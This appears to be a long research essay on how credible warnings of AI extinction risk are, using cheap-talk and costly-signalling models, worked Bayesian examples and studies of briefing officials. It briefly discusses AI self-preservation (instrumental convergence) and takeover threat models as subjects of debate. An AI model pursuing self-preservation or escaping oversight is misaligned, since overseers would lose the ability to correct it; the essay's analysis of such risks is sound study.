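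In the textbook version of the model, the danger lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only an expert knows the value. Suppose a minister wants precautions that match the danger exactly, the expert wants them stricter by 0.1, and each one's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the actual precautions and the level they want. Exact reports are useless, because the expert would inflate every figure and the minister would discount it. But the expert can still credibly tell the minister whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The minister would respond to "below" with precautions of 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65. An expert who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has nothing to gain by lying. If the expert wants precautions stricter by 0.25 or more, no message is credible, even a true one.

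Advocates of a halt to superintelligence want much more caution than most ministers do. Under the model, a minister should discount their warnings more if they have different aims than if they share the minister's aims and merely believe the danger is greater. The minister may struggle to tell which is true.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how people can convey information through an act when they can't do so through words. In his simplest example, able workers produce 2 and the rest produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, an able worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, while the others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't. Employers can then identify the able workers, even though education teaches the workers nothing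 in this example.

A costly signal is an act that a sincere person would find worth the sacrifice and an insincere one usually would not. The sacrifice alone doesn't prove that someone is sincere. A frightened researcher and a cynical one may give up the same salary by resigning, but only the frightened one gets something they want in return.

Political scientists adapted the idea to threats and promises between states. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted signals by when the sender pays and whether the final cost depends on what happens afterwards. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, published in 2023 by a think tank at Georgetown University, applied his four types to AI:

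- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start and can't get the money back, as when a government builds facilities for testing AI.
- Tied hands: the sender pays only for breaking a promise, as when a company publicly commits to testing its models and then skips a test.
- Instalment costs: the sender will have to pay later whatever happens, for example by submitting to years of checks on how data centres use their chips.
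- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but can recover the cost by behaving as promised. CSET gives the example of investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

An individual can use most of these too. A researcher who forfeits shares by resigning has sunk a cost, and one who publicly promises to resign if the company drops a safety rule has tied their hands.

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found each type. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalments made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The setting was international politics, so the results may not carry over to AI, but they suggest that small gestures by AI companies won't impress many people.

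Outsiders may also struggle to tell how much a company gave up by making a gesture. CSET classed Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot Claude ahead of ChatGPT as an instalment cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company lost its lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He may well be right, but his estimate is itself cheap talk. CSET also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A civil servant may see a sacrifice in a sum that a technology firm would consider a modest advertising budget.

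The larger difficulty is that this literature is mostly about intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for instance, applies the four mechanisms to a state about to gain a decisive advantage from AI that wants to convince a rival it won't abuse that advantage. The state knows its intentions better than the rival does. A researcher who warns of extinction also knows what they believe, but the outsider wants to know about the danger, and the researcher could be wrong about that.

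### What a sacrifice can prove

A costly signal shows that the speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. Sincerity is some evidence that the speaker is right if people are more likely to worry when there is something to worry about. The worked example below illustrates how strong that evidence might be, using assumed numbers that nobody has measured.

Suppose the science editor thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is high. She thinks an insider at an AI company would have an 80% chance of being sincerely worried if the danger is high, and a 40% chance if it isn't. A worried insider has a 90% chance of issuing a public warning, and an unworried one still has a 60% chance, perhaps because a warning makes their work sound important.

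If the danger is high, the chance that a given insider issues a warning is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

If it isn't, the chance is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.17, meaning the warning is about 1.17 times as probable if the danger is high as if it is not. The editor multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio, which raises her estimate from 10% to 11.5%.

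Suppose the insider makes a serious sacrifice, which worried insiders do with probability 0.05 and unworried ones with probability 0.002. The chance of seeing this sacrifice is 0.0404 if the warning is true and 0.0212 if it is false. The ratio is 1.91, which raises the editor's estimate from 10% to 17.5%.

The sacrifice is 25 times as likely from a worried insider as from an unworried one, so it is excellent evidence of sincerity. It raises the editor's probability that this insider is worried from 44% to 95%, but it raises her estimate of the danger by only 7.5 points. Even a sacrifice that no unworried person would make could prove only that the insider is worried, and worry is only twice as likely if the danger is high as if it is low (0.8 against 0.4). No sacrifice by this insider could therefore raise her estimate above 18.2%.

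That ceiling assumes that insiders are either worried or not. Some might be so alarmed that they would give up everything they own. If that degree of alarm were five times as common when the danger is high as when it is low, a sacrifice only they would make could have a ratio of up to 5. An enormous sacrifice can therefore be stronger evidence than a large one, but only if extreme alarm tracks the real danger more closely than ordinary worry does. Extreme alarm might track it less closely, since some people are prone to alarm.

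### Why outsiders should move by different amounts

Two outsiders who both initially put the risk at 10% can see the same resignation and reasonably reach different estimates, because they already had different views of the people giving the warning.

| What the outsider believes about insiders | Worried if danger is high | Worried if it is not | Highest possible ratio | Estimate after one sacrifice |
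|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry is a fair guide to danger | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 17.5% |
| This insider is certainly sincere | already counted | already counted | 1 | 10% |
| Worriers choose to work in the field | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11.1% |
| The warnings are mostly marketing | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 29% |

Proof that an insider is sincere tells an outsider nothing new if the outsider already accepts it. The sceptical post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* assumes that the experts who warn of extinction are acting in good faith. It suggests that a general foreboding about the future, together with motivated reasoning, may explain why so many intelligent people agree on something unreasonable. Even a hundred resignations, as proof of sincerity, wouldn't weaken that argument. But an outsider who takes this view should check that the 10% already accounts for the existence of all those sincere and worried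 experts, because it is easy to concede sincerity out of politeness without considering what it implies.

A warning from people in AI safety will also do little to persuade an outsider who thinks they took jobs there because they already feared AI. If so, the field would be full of worried people whether or not the danger was real.

An outsider who thought the warnings were marketing moves most, because they expected hardly anyone in the industry to mean what they said. The figures in the table also assume that sincere worry would be especially rare if there were nothing to fear. A cynic who thinks insiders are gullible as well as greedy should move less.

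Displays of sincerity therefore work best on cynics and least well on sceptics who have read the arguments and found them weak. Advocates would do better to discuss the arguments with these sceptics.

### Several warnings from the same circle

Resignations seldom come alone, but the editor can multiply their likelihood ratios only if each person came to worry independently. In that case, five sacrifices with a ratio of 1.91 each would take the editor from 10% to 74%.

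But suppose all five formed their view from the same books, the same online forum and one another, so that either all of them would worry or none would. The first sacrifice then shows that the shared view is sincere, and the other four mostly confirm it. The editor's estimate ends at about 18.2%, the same ceiling as before. Real cases fall between the two figures. A scientist who came to worry independently, or who argued against the idea for years, adds more evidence than another person with the same influences.

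The editor also has to consider how she heard about the sacrifice. The worked example assumes that she picked an insider beforehand and watched what that person did, but news reports pick out people who have already made a sacrifice. Under the assumed numbers, a company of a thousand people would have about 40 sacrifices if the danger is high and 21 if it isn't. The news that somebody has resigned is therefore almost no evidence, because somebody was nearly certain to resign in either case. She needs to know how many people stayed as well as how many resigned.

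### A reader who moved part of the way

One reader described changing their mind in enough detail to compare with this model. In October 2025, a LessWrong user with a background in social science and national security posted *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer had read blogs close to the AI safety world but had not thought much about AI risk.

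The reviewer's starting view was close to the cynic's in the table. Existential risk seemed far-fetched, something for a few experts to think about, like asteroid strikes. Talk of it also seemed "suspiciously aligned with the commercial incentives of AI executives", because it made their products sound impressive and drew attention away from present harms. The remedy usually proposed, more AI research, wouldn't hurt the companies financially.

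After reading the book, the reviewer was "really just not sure". Yudkowsky and Soares seemed "entirely sincere", and their proposal threatened technology companies' profits, which made them "much more convincing". The proposal involved little sacrifice, since neither man runs an AI company and would lose profits under a ban. It was still evidence of sincerity, because someone advertising for the industry would be very unlikely to call for its closure. Evidence of sincerity has to be something an insincere person would be unlikely to produce, and making a sacrifice is only one example.

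Besides sincerity, the reviewer was persuaded by the book's claim that nobody knows where the threshold of superintelligence lies, because it meant that recklessness could cause a catastrophe even if nobody built a dangerous AI on purpose. The remaining doubts were about substance, and evidence of sincerity, such as giving up a salary, couldn't resolve them. The reviewer couldn't see why an AI would want to survive, or why its drives would be boundless when people's many goals restrain one another. There might also be a period when an AI was strong enough to attack but weak enough to lose. The proposed treaty seemed feeble too, and the reviewer was surprised that the book ignored the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

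When asked in the comments for a probability, the reviewer preferred to say that the risk was real but impossible to quantify. The reviewer did accept at least a 10% chance of "something very bad", defined as more than half of humanity dying or suffering severely, and would instantly press a pause button that had no side effects.

An employee of a leading AI laboratory then asked what evidence would have shown that the industry's worries were sincere, and suggested three possibilities: the companies most willing to make sacrifices for safety also talk most about catastrophe, people often leave well-paid jobs to speak out, and executives tend to talk less about extinction as their companies grow, which would be odd if such talk attracted investors. No reply from the reviewer appears under the question.

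All three would help persuade a cynic, but they would do little for a reader who already thought Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere and still wondered why an AI would want to survive. The employee also claimed that people who know more about the technology generally get more worried. That is potentially stronger evidence, because it concerns whether learning more makes people worry. But outsiders have only the employee's word for it, and people who weren't worried may have had less reason to study the risks. A company could test the claim by asking new recruits how worried they are before they see its unreleased models, and again a year later.

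The review is by one person who chose to read the book, so we can't tell from it how outsiders in general respond. But it shows that a reader can be fully convinced the authors are sincere and still only partly accept their conclusion.

### The marketing hypothesis

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the cynical case in Undark in 2023, after the heads of several AI companies had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He gave two reasons why people who build AI might stress that risk. Talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company less than dealing with biased software, lost jobs or rising energy use. He also wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", because if AI is powerful enough to end the world, every business and government needs it.

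Calo nevertheless thought that most of the signatories were sincerely concerned, and counted some of them as friends. His version of the hypothesis is harder to refute than the claim that everyone is lying, because even a sincere warning could have spread because it suited the industry.

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page of their book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people with no corporate incentive were giving these warnings years before the companies existed. They told Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the pair co-founded OpenAI, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They add that the companies often play the risk down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but when he addressed Congress in 2023 he listed privacy,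 disinformation, cybersecurity and other concerns without mentioning that threat.

Other companies' behaviour also counts against the simple hypothesis. If talk of doom sold products, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia could have used it, but their leaders have mostly dismissed or avoided the subject. Mark Zuckerberg evidently didn't think Musk's warnings were good for business. Cade Metz's history of the field, *Genius Makers*, describes Zuckerberg meeting Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone them down, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm.

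This is good evidence against the idea that stoking fear helps every company, but weaker evidence against the idea that it helps some. A young laboratory competing for idealistic researchers might gain from a warning that would only embarrass a company selling office software. Executives' growing quieter doesn't settle the question either, since a cynic can say that Altman used fear while it was useful and dropped it when it wasn't. But that explanation doesn't predict very much, because it fits both the warnings and the silence.

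Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that the laboratories spent years warning of extraordinary danger while their business grew enormously. The warnings may not have caused the growth, but an outsider can no longer assume that a chief executive who gives one is risking the company. An employee who resigns and loses money to give a warning has made a personal sacrifice.

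Yudkowsky and Soares are right that executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave", and a reader who can follow the technical arguments can largely ignore the executives. But a reader who can't judge those arguments has to rely on other people's opinions, and motives affect how much each opinion is worth. *If Anyone Builds It* also appeals to opinion, citing a Nobel laureate and hundreds of nervous researchers.

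### Why worried people keep building

Many people find it hard to believe that someone fears AI if they keep building it. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* gives a 2026 version of this objection: if Anthropic's Mythos model is so dangerous, why did the company release a related model, Fable, and why is it fighting a government that is doing what Anthropic claims to want? Stratechery finds Anthropic's actions understandable and is more struck by how the company justifies them.

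The strength of the objection depends on how many sincerely worried insiders would make a sacrifice, such as leaving their jobs. In the worked example, 95% of them make no sacrifice, so an insider who stays at work lowers the editor's estimate only from 10% to 9.8%. If the editor thought that half of them would leave, the same insider's staying would lower it to 7.7%. Proof that the insider wasn't worried at all would lower it to 3.6%, but not to zero, because the editor assumes that one insider in five would be unworried even if the danger were high.

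Worried people may stay at the company because they expect a less careful rival to build the same thing if they stop, so that by leaving they would lose their influence and save nobody. But this reason is also convenient for anyone who wants to stay for the money. An outsider can learn more from what the company does when caution would put it at a disadvantage, such as whether it gives up a lead or supports a law that would bind it.

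### Crying wolf

Critics who call a warning marketing are saying that the speaker doesn't believe it. Those who accuse advocates of crying wolf may accept that the advocates are sincere but object that they have believed such warnings too often. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, has argued that people are starting to discount the predictions because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world.

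The usual example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI built in 2019. The company at first withheld the full model, citing possible misuse, and released it in stages over the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares this with the announcement of Mythos in April 2026. Jack Clark, who had publicly argued for withholding GPT-2, was by then a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amodei had led the team that built GPT-2. Anthropic said that Mythos could find thousands of unpatched security holes in every major operating system and browser. It gave access to only about forty companies, but an unauthorised group gained access the same day.

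Outsiders can fairly remember GPT-2 when the same people give another warning. But the fear then was of misuse, such as fake text, and nobody suggested the model might end the world. The claim about Mythos was also easier to check, since it was about whether security holes existed.

Defenders of the field say that critics rarely produce a dated forecast of catastrophe that failed. The best-known warnings of 2023 gave no date. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that year that AI smarter than humans would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Some groups proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless. Proposing rules is different from predicting a disaster, though critics often treat these proposals as failed predictions. Someone who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster can reasonably want rules for it while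 expecting that no disaster will happen.

This defence leaves outsiders with no track record to judge, because a person who never gives a date can never be proved wrong. Warnings of extinction are even harder to judge because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one, so the public record can contain only false alarms and warnings that are still unresolved. Advocates could build a track record by forecasting smaller things, such as what the next models will be able to do or how they will misbehave in tests. *The Confidence Game* cites later work by Sobel (1985), in which speakers who expect to be heard again may be more honest in order to build credibility. This incentive works only if listeners can check the speakers' record.

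A broader version of the charge is that people have always feared new technology. The investor Sarah Guo has said that everything from trains to electricity was once considered the end of the world. Victorians did worry that railway travel caused madness, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead electric wires, but neither fear was about the end of humanity. The Large Hadron Collider is a closer comparison, because in 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it in case it created a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists who understood the collider overwhelmingly said it was safe, whereas many of the people who understand AI are giving the warning, so that precedent is much less reassuring.

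In the worked example, false alarms should make the editor raise her estimate of how often insiders worry when there is little danger. If that estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.33, and a sacrifice by the insider puts her probability of danger at 12.7% instead of 17.5%. She can believe the insider is completely sincere and still discount the warning.

### Warnings between rival laboratories

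Rivals have a further reason to distrust a warning, since it could be a trick to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines this case with two competing laboratories. Each has a private system that gives early warning of danger, and must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

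The model has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", named after the tendency of some physical systems to stay as they are when conditions change. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for taking action, and even compelling warnings fail to produce coordinated action. The second is that selective disclosure, in which a laboratory picks evidence to make a warning look more severe, can undermine trust in whatever evidence it and its rival share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

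But being able to check on a rival doesn't always help. Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, describes a related model in which two firms race towards disaster and each can stop. With low trust, they always race to ruin. With intermediate trust, they may either both stop at once or race to ruin. Greater transparency can at first make things worse, because a firm that will quickly see whether its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to stop first. Transparency helps once detection is fast enough. This doesn't contradict the ICML model, which is about checking evidence of danger rather than a rival's conduct.

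The ICML model applies only loosely to warnings given to governments. A government can order a company to hand over its test results, which a rival can't do. It also doesn't lose customers if it takes a false warning seriously. But most officials are much less able than a rival laboratory to check the evidence, so the condition for credibility is harder to meet. Some officials also think like racers. Axios quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026 that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". An advocate from a nonprofit usually has only public arguments and no secret evidence, but can still lose trust in the same way by choosing the most alarming arguments. The model is also theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real laboratories behave like this.

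Its point about verification still applies, because evidence that an outsider can check doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that an insider knows of a test that an AI system would fail with probability 0.5 if the danger is high and 0.05 if it isn't. The insider's resignation would raise the science editor's estimate from 10% to 17.5%. If the editor, or someone she trusts, runs the test and the system fails, her estimate would rise from 10% to 53%, even if she thinks the insider is a fraud.

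## What officials believe, and what experiments show can move them

Surveys can show what officials think about AI. To learn whether a briefing changes anything, researchers have to brief a randomly chosen group of officials and compare them with the rest. The best experiments of this kind dealt with tax letters, veterans' benefits and college funding, so anyone who uses them to plan a campaign about extinction from AI has to judge how far the results apply.

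### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Most surveys about AI question the public or AI researchers, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. It received responses from 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local officials, drew the samples at random from places with more than 1,000 residents. Most of the places sampled were small, and the median municipality had about 5,000 people.

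The officials said what effects they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050, whether government should regulate it, and which of fifteen policies would benefit the country. Across the two years combined, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 53% a weaker American democracy, while 62% expected more innovation. None of the questions was about human extinction, so the answers show how worried local officials were about AI in general but don't show whether they believed it could kill everyone.

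Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16, though the difference between the two parties' shifts was not statistically significant. With samples this large, sampling error can't plausibly explain the overall 18-point rise. But the researchers questioned different people each year, so we don't know how many individuals changed their minds, or why. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out, news coverage surged, and legislators proposed many AI laws. Advocates' briefings probably had little to do with the rise, since few AI safety groups brief township councils.

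Support for particular policies did not change significantly, even for rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, which 72% favoured across the two years. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so the survey could have missed small changes. Still, support seems to have grown much more for regulation in general than for any specific rule, so this growth isn't necessarily progress for advocates who want a specific rule.

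Officials probably also became more pessimistic about AI, but the evidence for this is less clear. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in expected effects in their main analysis, which counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. When they instead treated those answers as missing and estimated them statistically, officials in 2023 were significantly more pessimistic about AI's effects on the economy, democracy and misinformation. On a separate question about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100, 37% of officials were positive and 35% negative in 2022, compared with 22% positive and 55% negative a year later.

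That last question also included a small experiment. Before answering, randomly selected officials read a prompt asking them to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. Advocates often use this kind of appeal to make a distant danger feel personal. The prompt had no statistically significant effect on the officials' answers. But it only encouraged them to think about the long term and didn't mention any danger, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a warning.

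Just over half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they may not have wanted the information very much.

Hatz and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for state or federal policymakers. Members of Congress have staff, party leaders and lobbyists to tell them about AI, and some have already taken public positions. Legislators' public statements, such as those Claude collected for *What Washington Says About AGI*, show only what they are willing to say aloud. To judge elite outreach, it would be far more useful to poll national legislators anonymously, asking them directly about extinction and asking the same people again a year later.

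### Experts are calmer than voters

Officials who feel uninformed may turn to experts, who may leave them less worried than their constituents are. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 authors from leading machine learning conferences and 400 registered US voters to rate 18 possible harms from AI. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would be worse if they happened.

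The researchers emailed about 8,000 experts, offering $50 for ten minutes' work. Only 1.5% took part, so those who did may be unusual, though it is hard to say in which direction. If the difference is real, it complicates efforts to reach officials through respected scientists, because a randomly chosen machine learning researcher would be more likely to reassure an official than to alarm one.

These experts may be calm because they have never studied the case for alarm. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same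 intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of those who knew that subject thought that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

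Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, advocates could reduce it by teaching. But a correlation can't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about it. A third trait, such as a taste for speculating about the far future, could also lead people both to read about AI safety and to worry about it. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field ran the survey. They knew the vocabulary well and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could account for much of the correlation. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

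The survey also included an experiment. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies; a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or, for comparison, a WIRED article on AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Their views barely changed, and changed about as much after the WIRED article as after the warnings.

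Only 87 people got past this stage, or roughly 22 for each reading, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The readings also took less than five minutes, and a month of study might do more. But this was the part of the survey that could have shown that information causes concern, and it didn't, so advocates shouldn't cite the correlation as proof that sceptical experts just need to read more.

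The answers also show that a general expression of concern can mean little. 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. An official who tells an advocate that extinction risk deserves attention may likewise think that advocates exaggerate it.

### Brazilian mayors and the reminder letter

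The best evidence that information can change what a government does comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with the help of a national association of municipalities, whose conventions thousands of local politicians attend.

For one of them they recruited 764 officials, most of them mayors. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then heard where a real study of such a programme had taken place and how large it was, and could learn its result by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, by the researchers' estimate, so they were curious enough to pay. (Some officials got the results free, so that the researchers could also observe people who weren't willing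 to pay.)

After seeing a result, officials moved their own estimates an average of about a third of the way towards it. About a quarter of them didn't change their estimates at all. The researchers looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept findings that fit one's existing opinion and discount the rest, and found no sign of it. This is encouraging evidence that politicians can listen, but the results they saw were about the effect of nursery programmes on test scores, and few politicians' careers depend on that question.

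The officials were less good at telling strong evidence from weak. One American study had about 38 times as many participants as another, so under standard assumptions officials should have given it 38 times as much weight relative to their previous views. They gave it only about five times as much. They may have trusted the small study too much, the large one too little, or both. If they treat evidence about AI the same way, a striking result from a single test could influence them nearly as much as one that many laboratories had repeated.

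The other experiment tested whether information changed policy as well as belief. It covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors came to a convention in Brasília in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of these mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor described trials in which such letters had worked, including one in Peru where they raised compliance by 10%, and handed out a short summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders.

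About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group used reminders. A mayor's attendance at the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 21 points. Only 38% of invited mayors attended, so inviting a mayor raised the likelihood by about 4 points. The smaller figure matters more to an organisation deciding whether to run such sessions, because it can invite mayors but can't make them attend.

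Officials in the tax departments reported almost the same effect as the mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors only claimed to send letters to please the researchers. The officials' estimates of how well letters work had also become more accurate, so the information seems to have spread from the mayors to their staff. Mayors who could not run for re-election were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, although the comparison was imprecise. This suggests that mayors wanted the policy to work and weren't only thinking of votes.

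The experiment can't show whether the research itself persuaded the officials, because the instructor might have achieved as much by recommending the letters without mentioning any trials. Hjort and colleagues also point out that they chose a policy that was cheap, easy to carry out and not politically sensitive.

### The same briefing from a lobbyist and from a staffer

For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three real lobbyists in two unnamed American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The researchers chose legislators at random, and the lobbyists gave them factual information about pending measures. The researchers then counted how many legislators publicly supported each measure, either by cosponsoring it (adding their name to the bill) or by posting on Twitter.

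| Who lobbied, and how | Subject | Sign of support | Support without the information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer advocate, in meetings | 16 bills on veterans | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| A college's lobbyist, by email | 2 education budget items | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| The same lobbyist a year later, by email and post | The same 2 items | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| President of a college association, by email | Student aid | Tweet | 0% | 0% |

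None of the differences was statistically significant. The lobbyists were well connected, and the college lobbyist had said that a few supportive tweets would be a big win for him. In his two experiments, all legislators received an email asking for a tweet and only some also received his research summary, so those experiments measured the effect of the summary, not of the request. In the last experiment, the lobbyist did not contact the comparison group, and nobody in either group tweeted.

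The experiment on veterans' bills is the closest to elite outreach as AI safety groups practise it. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature. He met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators in their offices and briefed each on four bills. Despite this access, his campaign produced no measurable gain in stated support.

A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to other randomly chosen legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he briefed them on. That was 10 percentage points above the comparison group, but the bills he was assigned happened to be more popular. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at 4 points. In an experiment the year before, which Adam Zelizer published in 2018, a briefing by the same staffer raised cosponsorship by about 5 points from just below 10%.

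The researchers conclude that legislators can learn from policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. This fits the theory of cheap talk, since a legislator has less reason to suspect a neutral staffer of exaggerating. It is plausible that legislators trust staff more than advocates, but the experiment can't establish this because it compared only one advocate with one staffer, who may have differed in tact, reputation or skill at explaining a bill. The samples were also small. By my rough calculation from the raw percentages, the advocate's result has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the staffer's 4 points.

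An experiment by Grose and colleagues in 2022 suggests that the setting matters too. As Camp and colleagues describe it, lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner, but did not work in the capitol building. Advocates could see this as a reason to build personal relationships before asking for anything, though critics of private persuasion could worry that the dinner made lobbying more effective without making the argument any better.

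### Constituents and colleagues

Legislators may respond more to voters than to experts. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan (2020), in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. Some evidence suggested that calls from constituents did persuade them.

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested the effect of public opinion more directly in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the state legislature, then sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents than those who received nothing. The study measured votes, which are a stricter test than tweets. The result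 implies that legislators often don't know what their constituents want and will act on that information if they get it.

But Butler and Nickerson gave legislators accurate figures, so a legislator who learned that the district disliked a proposal had a reason to oppose it. An AI safety group can use this method only where voters already agree with the group on the specific question the legislature is about to decide. Most voters may support "regulating AI" or reducing the risk of extinction and still oppose a treaty that would halt the development of better products. A poll also isn't much use to a politician unless it measures how important voters consider the issue, and in the survey for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* people ranked AI below most other problems.

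Legislators don't have time to study every bill, so they often follow a colleague who knows the subject, a habit that political scientists call cue-taking. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (Zelizer, 2019) reports two field experiments in a state legislature in which randomly chosen legislators received briefings. Zelizer found evidence that their colleagues became more supportive as well. ControlAI says that support spread in a similar way among the British politicians it briefed.

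If positions spread among legislators, a briefing can influence more people than those who attend it. This also makes briefings harder to evaluate, because when a briefed legislator persuades an unbriefed one, the comparison group becomes more supportive too and the briefing looks less effective than it was. Spreading might explain part of the disappointing result for the veterans' advocate, but probably not much of it. The legislators he met showed no sign of having been persuaded themselves, so they are unlikely to have persuaded their colleagues.

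### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares make the case for extinction risk from AI in a March 2026 discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin is a physicist and science educator at Harvard, and Soares is at MIRI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes using objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, though the survey was anonymous and he and Kestin acknowledge the study's weaknesses.

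About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Average confidence in the answers rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

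People who said they had known less about the subject moved further:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

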